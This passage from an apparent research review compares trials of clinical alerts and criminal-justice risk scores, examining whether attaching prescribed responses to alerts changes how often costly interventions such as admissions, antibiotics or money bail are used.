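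Ahmad and colleagues concluded that the result suggested "a limited utility of an information-alone approach". According to the trial's registration, Veeva's *Risk Evaluation and Its Impact on Clinical Decision Making*, the researchers planned to include links to treatment guidelines, so the alert may have offered more than the risk estimate. But the estimate itself didn't indicate a particular treatment. A patient with a 40% chance of dying within a year might need stronger drugs, a transplant or a conversation about how he wants to spend his last months.

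Most of the estimates also gave little cause for alarm. About 74% of patients had a risk below 15%, and another 20% had a risk between 15% and 30%. Only about 6%, or roughly 100 patients in the group whose clinicians saw the score, had a higher risk. Even if clinicians had changed their treatment of a third of these patients, this would have affected only about 2% of the group, and the trial could easily have missed it.

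Ahmad told MDedge that many clinicians may have paid little or no attention to the alert, which appeared a median of nine times per patient. If so, the trial is better evidence of alert fatigue than of how people respond to knowing a risk. Clinicians who never read the score would not have read instructions attached to it either, so alert fatigue needs a different remedy.

MARS-ED, a Dutch trial in the emergency department of Maastricht University Medical Center, avoided this problem because the study team presented the score directly to the doctor. The score came from RISKINDEX, software that used routine blood tests, age and sex to estimate a patient's chance of dying within 31 days. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports that the researchers randomised 1,303 patients and gave doctors the score for 644 of them, and that the score changed the treatment plan for one.

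RISKINDEX predicted deaths more accurately than the doctors did. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it gave the higher score to the one who died 84% of the time. The doctors' answers to questions about how concerned they were, how severe the illness was and whether a death would surprise them ranked the two patients correctly between 73% and 76% of the time. The score was higher than the doctor had expected for 26.6% of patients and lower for 24.6%, but almost nobody acted on the difference.

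Timing may explain this. The doctors saw the score only after they had assessed the patient and made a preliminary plan, and people may need a strong reason to change a plan they have just made. Many of the doctors may also have had no better option. Doctors decided to admit 62.5% of the patients in the trial, and a doctor who has already decided to admit a patient may have nothing else to do when she learns that his risk is higher than she thought.

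Doctors in both groups answered the questions about their own impressions, according to the protocol, *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED)*. Answering them could have made doctors in the comparison group unusually attentive to risk, which would have hidden some of the score's effect. But this cannot explain why only one plan in 644 changed, because that figure does not come from comparing the groups. Each group had 45 deaths, but the trial was too small to show whether the score affected health.

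In 2026, Keim‐Malpass, Ratcliffe and Clark published a trial covering 10,422 stays on an 85-bed heart ward at the University of Virginia. For some patients but not others, staff could watch the patient's predicted risk rise and fall at the bedside. Software calculated this risk from continuous measurements of the heart and breathing. The researchers taught staff how to use the display but did not require any response to it.

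The main outcome was the number of hours patients spent free of serious deterioration, defined as death, cardiac arrest, or an emergency operation, breathing tube or transfer to intensive care. The display made no clear difference to this number. Because the outcome includes several costly interventions, it would probably have shown a large increase in them, unless the display had also prevented many deaths or cardiac arrests. It did not include smaller interventions, such as extra blood tests or scans.

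This trial is harder to interpret than the others because staff moved 11% of the patients into or out of beds with a display, and the researchers excluded these patients from the analysis after the move. Staff tended to move sicker patients to beds with a display, which suggests that they found the displays useful, or at least wanted to watch those patients more closely. The trial may therefore have lost data on many of the patients for whom the display mattered most.

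### Why some signals led to action

The trials differ in who saw the signal, how urgent it seemed and whether there was an obvious response. The table's urgency ratings are informal, and anyone who makes them already knows the trials' results.

| Signal | Who saw it | Apparent urgency | Obvious response | Change in interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid alarm (DOT-HF) | Patient, then doctor | High | See the patient, perhaps admit | Visits tripled and admissions rose |
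| Low oxygen reading | Emergency staff | High | Admit | Admissions rose from 25% to 41% |
| Kidney injury pop-up (2021) | Everyone who could order treatment | Moderate | More tests, perhaps fluids | Slightly more tests and drips |
| Bedside risk display | Ward staff | Varied | Look at the patient | No clear change in emergencies |
| 31-day risk of death (MARS-ED) | Emergency doctor with a plan already made | Moderate | Admit, if not already planned | One plan in 644 changed |
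| One-year risk of death (REVEAL-HF) | Clinician entering orders | Low | None | No clear change |

Interventions rose most when the signal suggested an immediate problem with a standard response. A low oxygen reading suggests that the baby needs oxygen, which a hospital can provide, whereas a one-year risk of death doesn't suggest a particular treatment or a time to act. This fits the earlier model of blame and effort, in which people act too often if they expect serious blame for waiting and acting takes little effort.

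The DOT-HF alarm was unusual because it went to the patient. A doctor will find it harder to dismiss a worried patient in her consulting room than to close a pop-up. The patient also does most of the work of arranging the visit, and he will remember the alarm if the doctor sends him home and he gets worse. In the model, this lowers the effort of acting and raises the penalty for not acting, both of which encourage intervention.

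The cost of a response only partly explains whether alerts made it more common. In the 2021 kidney trial, as one would hope, cheap responses such as urine tests and drips became more common while specialist consultations and dialysis did not. But hospital admissions are expensive, and they rose in both DOT-HF and the oxygen trial. This may be because the doctor who orders an admission does not pay for it.

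The oxygen trial and MARS-ED both involved emergency doctors deciding whether to admit a patient. The Toronto doctors had the oxygen reading while they were deciding, knew it well from years of practice and had customary levels at which to worry. The Maastricht doctors got an unfamiliar score after they had made a plan. If these differences matter, whoever runs a monitor could change how often people intervene just by changing when they see its output. But the Toronto doctors were also treating babies, and their trial compared two different readings, whereas MARS-ED compared a score with no score.

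Two trials from earlier sections fit less well. In INFANT, caesareans did not clearly increase, even though a red alert about a baby's heart rate was urgent and had an obvious response. Preventive treatment doubled in the Utrecht trial, where the alert was a figure for the risk of nausea and hardly urgent. An obvious and cheap response may matter more than urgency. That would explain both results, but not the admissions in DOT-HF and Toronto.

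The researchers in each trial randomised who would see a signal, but not whether it was an alarm or a percentage, or whether it went to a patient or a doctor. The trials also differ in their patients, countries, decades and size, and with so few of them it is easy to find a pattern after the fact, so the comparison is suggestive at best. A better test would randomise whether one alert, such as the fluid alarm, went to the patient or only to the doctor.

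In these trials, less guidance did not go with more overuse. REVEAL-HF, MARS-ED and the bedside display showed people a risk and left the response to them, and interventions hardly changed. DOT-HF had the most detailed procedure and one of the largest increases, although OptiLink HF, a later trial that used a similar fluid signal, found no such increase. If missing instructions were the main cause of overuse, one would expect roughly the opposite.

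## Trials that told people what to do after the alert

A more direct test is to add instructions to an alert and see whether costly interventions become rarer, or at least better targeted. Several research teams have tested alerts that came with a set response. The results from the teams in Utrecht and St Louis are the most relevant, because both teams had already tested much the same signal with less guidance.

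### What a prescribed response contains

A complete prescribed response has six parts: a trigger, a first check, an action, a person responsible, a time limit, and an end point at which that person can close the case. *A Randomized Trial of Real-Time Automated Clinical Deterioration Alerts* (Kollef, Chen and colleagues, 2014) describes a response with all six at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis, Missouri. Software there searched patients' records for signs that they were about to get much worse. When a patient's score passed a set level, the software messaged a nurse on the rapid response team, which goes to patients who are suddenly in danger. The nurse had to respond within 20 minutes, and began by scoring the patient's vital signs. The team then considered how much treatment the patient wanted, which drugs and tests the patient needed, and whether immediate support such as oxygen or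 fluids was necessary. They could leave the patient's care as it was, check vital signs more often, move the patient to intensive care or call for resuscitation.

The list included leaving the patient's care unchanged, so a nurse who examined him and did nothing more had followed the procedure. Someone who gets an alert with no prescribed response does not have that protection if the patient later gets worse.

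Engineers who design alarms for refineries and chemical plants are stricter than hospitals about what counts as an alarm. ISA-18.2, an American standard, treats an alarm as a signal that requires a timely response from the operator, so a signal that requires no response should not be an alarm. Under EEMUA 191, a widely used British guide, designers should also define that response in advance.

Airliners have two kinds of collision warning. A traffic advisory warns pilots of a nearby aircraft, which they should look for, but they should not manoeuvre because of the advisory alone. A resolution advisory instructs them to climb or descend, and they must normally obey it even if an air traffic controller has told them otherwise. This works well partly because a short climb is very likely to prevent the collision and has almost no downside if the warning is false. Few medical alerts have a response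 that is as reliable and has as little downside.

### Adding a recommendation to the nausea score

After the first Utrecht trial, in which the nausea score led to more treatment but no clear benefit, the hospital added a recommendation to the score. Kappen and colleagues compared 1,483 patients from before and after the change. Anaesthetists gave higher-risk patients an average of 0.5 more drugs each. The odds of nausea fell by 40% (odds ratio 0.60, 95% interval 0.43 to 0.83), and by 55% in high-risk patients. If 43% of patients would otherwise have been sick, as in the first trial's comparison group, a 40% fall in the odds would reduce that to about 31%.

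Doctors may have given more drugs in the second trial, so we can't conclude that the instructions made the score useful. The first trial's finding that treatment doubled comes from a statistical model that adjusts for patients' risk and for differences between doctors. The raw counts differ much less.

| Predicted risk in the first trial | Treatments per patient, no score | Treatments per patient, score shown | Sick, no score | Sick, score shown |
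|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–18% | 0.26 | 0.20 | 18% | 20% |
| 33–37% | 0.64 | 0.63 | 38% | 34% |
| 52–59% | 0.91 | 1.21 | 64% | 58% |
| 59–81% | 1.02 | 1.51 | 69% | 68% |
| All patients | 0.66 | 0.75 | 43% | 41% |

The researchers had assumed that each drug prevents about a quarter of episodes. On that assumption, the additional 0.09 treatments per patient would spare about one patient in 100 an episode, an effect the trial was unlikely to detect. Most of the apparent waste in the first trial may therefore not have been real, because patients received little additional treatment.

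This cannot be the whole explanation. When doctors saw the score, the tenth of patients at highest risk got about half a drug more each on average, as large an increase as the recommendation produced later. The extra drugs should have spared about 8 in 100 of these patients, but the difference was only 1 in 100. The Utrecht researchers suggested that the drugs may work less well in ordinary patients than in the selected patients of drug trials, but that would not explain why the same drugs seemed to work so well in the second study.

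Part of the answer may be that the second study was not randomised. It included only patients who stayed in hospital, while about a third of those in the first trial went home the same day. It also compared the recommendation with usual care, not with the score alone. The case that a recommendation adds something to a score therefore rests on comparing two studies with different patients, designs and dates.

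The doctors' accounts do make it plausible. In interviews with Kappen and colleagues, the anaesthetists described nausea as a side effect of anaesthesia and said they worried more about serious complications, so they had little reason to work out what to do about a percentage shown without advice. In a later survey, completed by 53 of the trial's 57 doctors, those who had worked with the score were keener to get a recommendation than those who had not. Kappen and colleagues note that earlier reviews of decision support had also favoured recommendations. They caution that these reviews compared tools for very different problems, and that most of the evidence showed that behaviour changed but not why.

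How the advice reaches the doctor matters too. *Automated feedback modestly improves perioperative treatment adherence of postoperative nausea and vomiting* covers 57,401 patients treated between 2015 and 2017. Anaesthetists first got emails about which of their patients had been sick, and later got daily emails before surgery that recommended treatment for each patient. The gain in adherence was modest. A doctor who reads a recommendation in the morning may have forgotten it by the time she needs it.

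In Utrecht the instructions led to more intervention, as their designers intended. Kappen and colleagues conclude that a hospital that wants to nearly eliminate nausea must use the drugs more liberally and recommend them at lower risk levels. That may well be right for cheap drugs with mostly mild side effects. But the study analysed only the number of drugs and the frequency of nausea, so it can't show at what point another drug would do more harm than good.

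### Warnings that a patient is getting worse

The St Louis hospital ran two randomised trials on the same eight wards with almost the same software. *A trial of a real‐time Alert for clinical deterioration* (2013) reports the first, which ran for most of 2011. On four wards, the software paged the charge nurse, who runs the ward during a shift. The nurse then had to assess the patient and phone the responsible doctor, or call the rapid response team if the patient was already much worse. On the other four wards, the software recorded the alerts but did not send them to anyone.

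These instructions covered whom the nurse should call but not what the doctor should do in response, and the researchers did not check whether the nurses made the calls. On the wards with alerts, 16% of flagged patients went to intensive care and 11% died, compared with 14% and 10% on the wards without alerts. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The second trial, in 2013, used the fuller response with the rapid response nurse and the 20-minute limit. It randomised 571 flagged patients individually. Again, the two groups had almost the same rates of transfer to intensive care (17.8% with the response and 18.2% without) and death (7.3% and 7.7%), but patients whose alerts reached the nurse left hospital about a day earlier on average.

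Kollef and colleagues also counted what happened to each patient in the 24 hours after the alert, which few studies of this kind do.

| Started within 24 hours of the alert | Nurse received the alert | Nobody received it |
|---|---|---|
| New antibiotics | 32.2% | 42.5% |
| Continuous heart monitoring | 69.2% | 61.8% |
| Continuous oxygen monitoring | 7.0% | 2.1% |
| Rapid infusion of fluids | 2.4% | 4.9% |
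| Breathing support through a mask | 6.0% | 3.1% |
| Call from the response nurse to the patient's doctor | 28.7% | 19.6% |

Patients in the alert group had more monitoring and fewer new antibiotics, as one would hope if a trained nurse examines each patient before treatment. But the trial included 17 such comparisons, so about one would probably look significant by chance. Three looked significant: antibiotics, oxygen monitoring and calls to doctors. The fall in antibiotics was large, but monitoring costs did not fall, so the trial does not show that the response saved work. It is also unclear whether the patients who went without antibiotics had needed them.

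Two features of the trial made an effect hard to detect. First, ward nurses could still call the rapid response team on their own initiative, and did so for 16.5% of patients whose alerts stayed hidden. The team was already busy on these wards, with 415 calls in 2012, up from 121 in 2009. Second, the trial was small. Its results are compatible with a true intensive care transfer rate anywhere from about 12% to 25% in the alert group.

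Transfers to intensive care are as hard to interpret as the hospital admissions in the DOT-HF trial of heart implants because, as Kollef and colleagues point out, an early transfer may be a good response to a warning. The total could stay the same even if the nurse prevented some transfers and sensibly brought others forward.

The software was also wrong more often than its designers had planned. They had set the alert threshold so that each ward would get one or two alerts a day, and expected 40% of flagged patients to need intensive care. In 2011, 15% did, and in 2013, 18% did. During development, they tested the software on a single 24-hour period for each patient and aimed to flag only 2.4% of those who would not need intensive care. On the wards, it recalculated the score whenever new data arrived and flagged anyone whose score ever passed the threshold, which included 10.4% of the patients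 who did not need intensive care. The repeated scoring probably explains much of the increase, though differences between the development patients and the ward patients may also have contributed.

### Better results from weaker designs

Three other hospital studies with set responses had more encouraging results. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) studied a programme in which nurses at a remote site reviewed flagged patients' records before involving a hospital's rapid response team. Patients whose alerts led to this process were 16% less likely to die within 30 days than comparable patients (adjusted relative risk 0.84, 95% interval 0.78 to 0.90).

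The remote nurses verify alerts with almost no burden on the ward. Kaiser Permanente (2020), the American health care organisation that developed the programme, says they spare bedside staff unnecessary interruptions. It credits the better outcomes to its workflow and to cooperation between staff as well as to the software, so the study cannot show how much each contributed.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) evaluates alerts paired with a joint response procedure for nurses and doctors at an American university hospital. The software alerted staff only when a patient's score reached a set level. Patients just above and below that level are much alike, so a sudden difference in outcomes there is probably due to the alert and the response to it. The share of patients who needed a rapid response team, intensive care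 or resuscitation was 10.4 percentage points lower just above the threshold than just below it.

All three of these costly interventions became rarer, which is the opposite of what critics of alerts fear. But the interval ran from 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the true effect could be tiny. The result also applies only to patients near the threshold, who made up 963 of the 9,938 in the study. If the procedure had already brought a nurse and a doctor to the bedside, staff may have had less reason to call the rapid response team, even for a patient who was just as ill.

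*Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) compared two ward areas of a British hospital before and after software began sending abnormal vital signs directly to the rapid response team. Notifications rose from 405 to 524, and more of them led to fluids, antibiotics or drugs that open the airways. Deaths fell from 8.1% (173 of 2,139 patients) to 6.5% (147 of 2,263).

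| Study | Prescribed response | Design | Costly interventions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St Louis, 2011 | Charge nurse assesses the patient and phones a doctor | Randomised wards | No clear change in intensive care transfers | No clear change |
| St Louis, 2013 | Response nurse attends within 20 minutes | Randomised patients | No clear change in transfers, fewer new antibiotics | No clear change |
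| Escobar and colleagues | Remote nurse screens the alert, then contacts the response team | Not randomised | Not among the main results | 16% lower |
| University hospital, 2024 | Joint procedure for nurses and doctors | Comparison at the alert threshold | 10.4 points fewer escalations | Not a separate main result |
| Subbe and colleagues | Software notifies the response team | Before and after | More calls and treatments | 8.1% to 6.5% |

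The results differed more by study design than by the response prescribed. Neither randomised trial found fewer deaths or transfers, while all three other studies found an improvement. Hospital mortality changes for many reasons, and without randomisation, an improvement can easily be attributed to an alert that didn't cause it. The programmes in those three studies may also have been better, and the St Louis trials may have been too small to show a modest benefit.

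Kollef, Heard and colleagues (2016) report in *Mortality and Length of Stay Trends* that deaths on the same eight wards in St Louis fell from year to year until 2014, after the hospital introduced its rapid response system in 2006 and began adding the alerts in 2009. The two randomised trials of the alerts, which took place during these years, did not find that the alerts reduced deaths. Without those trials, someone might have credited the alerts with the decline.

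It is similarly unclear how strictly to enforce a response. *Emergency critical care*, a review of emergency treatment outside intensive care, cites a systematic review that found no link between the make-up of rapid response teams and patients' outcomes. The best results came from experienced, dedicated teams that staff were obliged to call. But a hospital that makes and follows such a rule may be well run in other ways, so the rule may not fully explain the better results.

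A prescribed response can also lead to less treatment. In Subbe and colleagues' study, the number of patients with an order not to attempt resuscitation rose from 99 to 135. Kaiser Permanente reports that flagged patients were less likely to die without a referral to palliative care. The St Louis procedure also began with the patient's goals. An alert may help a dying patient most by prompting staff to ask whether he wants intensive care. If the prescribed response includes this conversation, an alert could reduce overuse even when it correctly predicts that the patient will get worse.

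### Making people review a case

The US Department of Veterans Affairs tested a response that consisted only of reviewing the patient's case. Its software estimates which patients on opioid painkillers are most likely to overdose, attempt suicide or have a similar emergency. The trial required hospital teams to review patients above a set level of risk, and the department extended this requirement to more patients at randomly chosen dates. Deaths from all causes were about a fifth lower over roughly four months among patients who came under the requirement.

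The rule required a review but left the treatment open, which matters because the obvious drastic response, stopping the painkillers abruptly, can harm patients. A reviewer could instead treat a patient's depression, supply a drug that reverses overdoses or find that the patient's care was already sound. The trial suggests that an organisation can require a response without requiring a costly intervention. It is surprising, though, that a review of records would prevent so many deaths so quickly, and the result would be more convincing if another health system repeated it.

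### Instructions that changed little

OptiLink HF tested a prescribed response to a signal much like the one in DOT-HF, the trial in which an audible alarm in a heart implant led to more hospital admissions. In OptiLink HF, the implant silently sent a text message to the doctor, who had to review the implant's data, phone the patient and follow a set procedure for assessing symptoms and starting treatment. *Fluid status telemedicine alerts for heart failure*, by Drexler, Oswald and colleagues, reports that 45.0% of the 505 patients with alerts died or went into hospital with heart or circulation problems, compared with 48.1% of the 497 without alerts. The hazard ratio was 0.87 (95% interval 0.72 to 1.04), which is compatible with a worthwhile benefit or none.

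Most alerts led to no treatment. According to Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology's *Automated Pulmonary Congestion Alert No Benefit In Heart Failure Trial* (2015), the fluid signal passed its limit 1,748 times.

| What happened to the signals | Approximate number | Share of all signals |
|---|---|---|
| The message did not reach the doctor | 420 | 24% |
| The message arrived but the doctor took no medical action | 930 | 53% |
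| The doctor acted, usually by changing drugs | 400 | 23% |

Messages failed to arrive because patients were already in hospital, had gone on holiday without the transmitter or were offline. Michael Böhm, who led the study, said patients would have to stay online all the time for outcomes to improve. The larger problem was that doctors took no action on 70% of the messages that did arrive, because the patient had no visible signs or symptoms of worsening heart failure.

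It is hard to say whether these doctors were neglecting the alerts or handling them well. Asking about symptoms by phone is easy, and if most signals are false, ending most cases after a phone call prevents a lot of needless treatment. But the signal was supposed to give warning before symptoms appear. A doctor who treats only patients with symptoms will dismiss the early warnings along with the false ones, and the system then has little chance of preventing anything. In that case the fault would lie in the choice of first check, and following the procedure more closely would not fix it.

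Hospital admissions did not rise in OptiLink HF as they had in DOT-HF. The quiet message to the doctor and the phone call before any visit are plausible reasons. But the trials also differed in their patients and size, so comparing them can't establish that the alert procedure caused the difference.

After kidney alerts showed no clear benefit, researchers at Yale and Johns Hopkins tested much more specific advice in a trial called KAT-AKI. When software detected kidney injury, a doctor and a pharmacist read the patient's record and wrote individual recommendations, usually within an hour. They wrote recommendations for all of the roughly 4,000 patients but sent them to staff for only half. Staff carried out about 34% of the recommendations they received within a day. For the other patients, they carried out about 24% without seeing them, since much of the advice was what they would have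 done anyway.

The recommendations therefore changed about one decision in ten. About 20% of patients whose doctors got advice died, needed dialysis or had worsening kidney injury within two weeks, compared with 18% of the others, a difference that may well be due to chance. Doctors may have followed the advice too rarely for it to make much difference, or the advice itself may not have been good. The trial can't separate these explanations, but it shows that prompt, patient-specific instructions from experts are not enough to ensure that an alert benefits patients.

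### When nobody knows the right response

A Japanese trial addressed a more basic problem with the fluid alert. Doctors did not know how to treat patients who felt well but whose implants signalled fluid in the lungs. The researchers enrolled 156 patients at ten hospitals. To remove some false alarms, they counted an alert as true only if the electrical measurement had dropped by at least 4% from its usual level. In 57 such episodes, they randomly assigned the patient to a week of a diuretic, which makes the body pass more water; a nitrate patch, which widens blood vessels; or advice to cut down on salt, water and activity.

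The implant's measurement improved in all three groups. A hormone that indicates strain on the heart fell significantly in the two groups that took drugs but not in the group that got advice. However, a direct comparison of the groups found no clear difference in how much the hormone changed, which weakens the evidence for the drugs. Nobody went into hospital for heart failure in the month after treatment, but with only 19 patients per group and such a short follow-up, there may have been no admissions to prevent.

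The trial also had no untreated group. Patients entered it when their measurements were unusually bad, and such measurements often return towards normal on their own, so all three treatments may have worked, or none of them. Both the diuretic group and the advice group had signs of reduced kidney function after the week, so even a mild treatment may do harm.

A prescribed response to this alert could be a diuretic, a patch or a leaflet, but there is no good evidence for any of them. Requiring all doctors to use the same one would not make it the right choice. A better rule might require a low-cost check, allow several treatments and require a record of the results, so that the hospital could eventually learn which treatments helped.

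Any response also depends on an alert occurring and the patient coming in. Patients who did not receive a trial treatment had 21 hospital admissions for heart failure. In 8 cases, the signal had not dropped or had not reached the alert level. In the other 13, it had reached the alert level, but staff could not contact the patient or the patient refused to come in.

### Sepsis and compulsory treatment

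Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs fast treatment, so hospitals often require blood tests, antibiotics and fluids within a few hours. It is also easy to mistake for other conditions. A prescribed response therefore seems most necessary for sepsis alerts, but it is also most likely to cause overuse there.

Suppose 15% of a hospital's sepsis alerts are true and its rule requires antibiotics after every alert. For every 1,000 alerts, 850 patients without sepsis get the drugs. By the action threshold, this is still worthwhile if the benefit of treating a patient with sepsis is more than about 5.7 times the harm of treating one without it. A first dose of antibiotics could easily meet that standard, but a full course might not, since it exposes the patient to more side effects and encourages resistant bacteria. Much of the overuse could therefore come from having a rule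 for starting antibiotics but none for stopping them. A rule that also required doctors to review the test results after two days and end the treatment if they were negative could keep most of the benefit and avoid much of the harm.

Doctors can treat more after a sepsis alert even when no rule tells them to. Before its two trials, the St Louis hospital had introduced a sepsis alert on its wards, and *A trial of a real‐time Alert for clinical deterioration* cites an earlier study in which this led to more antibiotics, fluids, oxygen and tests. In the 2013 trial, by contrast, a nurse examined each flagged patient and new antibiotics became less common. The examination may not explain the difference, because the earlier alert named sepsis, which brings a treatment to mind before the doctor sees the patient, while the 2013 alert warned only that the patient might get worse.

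The best evidence against the worry about overuse is SCREEN, a randomised trial of about 60,000 patients in five Saudi hospitals. Wards switched on a simple sepsis alert on randomly chosen dates. With the alert, patients were about 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days. In the hours after an alert, staff tested more patients' blood for lactate, a sign of sepsis, and ordered fluids about twice as often. If the alert really did reduce deaths, much of this extra treatment was probably worthwhile, and hospitals without alerts had been doing too little.

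The other results were mixed. Resistant bacteria became less common, which one would not expect if the alert had led to widespread needless use of antibiotics. But more patients needed dialysis, and more caught *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics can bring on. The trial ran through the first year and a half of the covid pandemic, when hospitals and their patients were changing quickly. Every ward moved from no alert to an alert, so the researchers had to use statistics to separate the alert's effect from those changes. SCREEN tested a prompt to assess patients for sepsis, so a hospital that plans to make treatment compulsory should not take its result as reassurance.

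### Whether anyone counted unnecessary interventions

None of these studies made the number of unnecessary interventions a main outcome. Most only counted interventions, such as drugs, transfers to intensive care or calls to a response team. SCREEN came closer by measuring some of the harms that antibiotics can do. OptiLink HF also came closer by recording why doctors decided against treatment, but it did not record whether the treatments they gave were needed.

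KAT-AKI counted how many recommendations staff carried out, and the study of nausea emails measured how closely anaesthetists followed the advice. These figures can help explain why an alert had no effect, but they don't show whether patients needed the treatment. If a rule calls for too much treatment, staff who follow it perfectly will overtreat patients. To measure overuse, researchers would have to take a sample of treated patients and ask independent experts whether each one had needed the treatment, without telling them which patients had set off an alert.

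## Risk scores and flags in courts, child protection, policing and banking

A doctor who acts on a false alert is trying to help the patient, but when a judge jails a defendant or a bank closes an account because of one, the decision is meant to protect someone else. The people harmed by overuse in these settings have little influence over it, and hardly anyone counts them. The evidence is patchier than in medicine. Researchers have run randomised trials in bail courts and child protection, but the evidence on police lists, school monitoring and bank reports is observational. One study of bail is unusually useful because the guidance changed while the risk score stayed the same.

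### Kentucky adds a recommendation to its bail scores

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides the terms on which the defendant can leave jail before trial. The judge may require money bail, a sum the defendant must post to be released. Defendants who cannot pay stay in jail, so money bail is a costly intervention even though some people pay it easily.

From March 2011 to June 2013, Kentucky used a checklist to predict whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested. It gave up to 24 points, mostly for criminal history, and sorted defendants into low risk (0–5), moderate risk (6–13) and high risk (14–24). A court officer phoned the judge within a day of the defendant's arrival in jail, and the judge decided in a few minutes. At first the officer could mention the risk level, but no recommendation came with it. In June 2011 a new state law recommended release without money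 bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, but made no recommendation for those at high risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied the change using about 131,000 cases. Before the law, judges released only 32% of defendants without money bail, although 90% were at low or moderate risk. Albright compared how decisions changed for low- and moderate-risk defendants with how they changed for high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. Release without money bail became about 50% more common for the low- and moderate-risk group.

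The recommendation may not explain the whole increase, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the level in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright found that the recommendation alone increased release without money bail by 30–40% for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. As a further check, Albright looked at people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low-risk, so the level added no new information, yet their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

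This is the best evidence so far that missing guidance can contribute to heavy use of a costly intervention. It doesn't show that the scores caused the heavy use, because the study had no group without scores, and Kentucky's judges may have relied on money bail for decades. The study was also not randomised. The same law, which ran to about 150 pages, required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. Albright left those offences out, but other changes could still have affected the groups differently.

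Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the criticism a judge would face for a mistake. In the model, a judge faces criticism if someone she released without money bail then misses court or commits a crime, but not if she had set money bail. She also dislikes detaining people. Suppose money bail leads to detention half the time, and she minds detaining someone a tenth as much as she minds the criticism. She will set money bail whenever the risk of misconduct is above 5%. If a recommendation to release halves the criticism, because she can say she was following the state's advice, her threshold rises to 10%. In the earlier model of blame and effort, this is the same as halving the penalty D.

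Most judges already knew the risk levels, so the recommendation should have changed very little if it had only conveyed information. The results are therefore hard to explain without some change in incentives. Blame may not be the only incentive that changed, because having to give a reason for setting bail takes a little effort, and some judges may have wanted to follow the legislature's wishes.

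The recommendation reduced bail because it was lenient. Albright calculates that a cutoff matching the judges' earlier practice would have recommended release only for scores below 4. A cutoff of 2 would have pushed judges towards setting bail more often, with the same risk scores. Albright also cites Hausman's study of US immigration detention, where release rates fell by half after officials removed release recommendations from the software. The software's predictions changed at the same time, so that study cannot isolate the effect of the recommendations.

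Kentucky judges ordered bail less often, but Megan Stevenson, who studied the same law in 2018, found only a small increase in the share of defendants released. The change in judges' behaviour also faded as they returned to their old habits, and missed court dates and new crimes rose somewhat. Perhaps many of the defendants newly spared money bail could have paid it. It is therefore unclear how much of the earlier bail was overuse and how much was a harsh way of preventing some real misconduct.

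Risk scores can shield judges from criticism for harsh decisions as well as lenient ones. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), which drew on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, found that they invoked risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. A judge who already wants to set bail may cite a high score as the reason. Interviews cannot show how often this happens, or how many of these judges would have been just as punitive without a score.

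### Randomised trials in Wisconsin and Utah

Dozens of American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that scores defendants from 1 to 6 on their risk of missing court and, separately, on their risk of committing a new crime. It also flags those at high risk of violent crime. The tool uses the defendant's age and eight or nine facts about their criminal history and current charge. Each jurisdiction adapts a set of rules to its own priorities, and these rules turn the scores into a recommendation that the judge may ignore.

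In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff gave the judge the scores and recommendation if the case number ended in an even digit. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed the first year of data and found little overall effect on decisions. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 9,855 first arrests from a later trial in four Utah counties, which randomised by defendant.

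The table shows the share of defendants who received cash bail. The shares are calculated from the counts and percentages in the Utah paper and in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), which covers the same 1,891 Dane County cases.

| Share given cash bail | Judge did not see the tool | Judge saw the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County, tool recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |
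| Dane County, tool recommended release without it | 15% | 11% |
| Dane County, all defendants | 25% | 26% |
| Utah, tool did not recommend release without bail | 85% | 84% |
| Utah, tool recommended release without bail | 80% | 72% |
| Utah, all defendants | 82% | 76% |

In Dane County, the tool moved some decisions toward cash bail and others away from it, and the changes almost cancelled out. Judges agreed with the recommendation in about 75% of cases when they saw it and 70% when they did not. If they had always followed it, about 36% of defendants would have had to post cash bail instead of 25%. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that this would probably have been a mistake, because the tool was more likely than the judges to recommend cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble if released. Showing the recommendation to judges did not make their decisions more accurate.

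Utah's judges made the first decision from paperwork, without hearing from the defendant or a lawyer. They were far harsher than the tool, and when they didn't see its recommendation, they set cash bail for four out of five of the people it would have released without bail. When they did see it, they set cash bail for just under three out of four. A non-binding recommendation therefore moved decisions closer to it in both places, but most of the Utah judges' disagreement with it remained.

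Neither trial can separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the scores, because neither had a group that saw the scores without a recommendation. Green and Chen's online experiment did include such a group.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) gives the final results for Dane County. Intervention increased most clearly among defendants with a score of 5 for the risk of new crime. Court officials set bail of up to $500 for 30% of them when the tool was available and 19% when it was not. The use of high bail hardly changed. Across the whole trial, the tool made no detectable difference to new crimes, missed court dates or the number of days people spent in jail.

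Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The scores did not separate risky from safe defendants very well, and bail seems to have deterred few people. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released without bail but not if they had to post a small amount. If judges cannot identify these people, they have to set bail for about 20 defendants to stop one from misbehaving. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful the misconduct and the bail are, but a better alert or a clearer instruction to set bail would do little to improve the ratio. The 5% estimate is uncertain because nobody can observe the same defendant both with and without bail.

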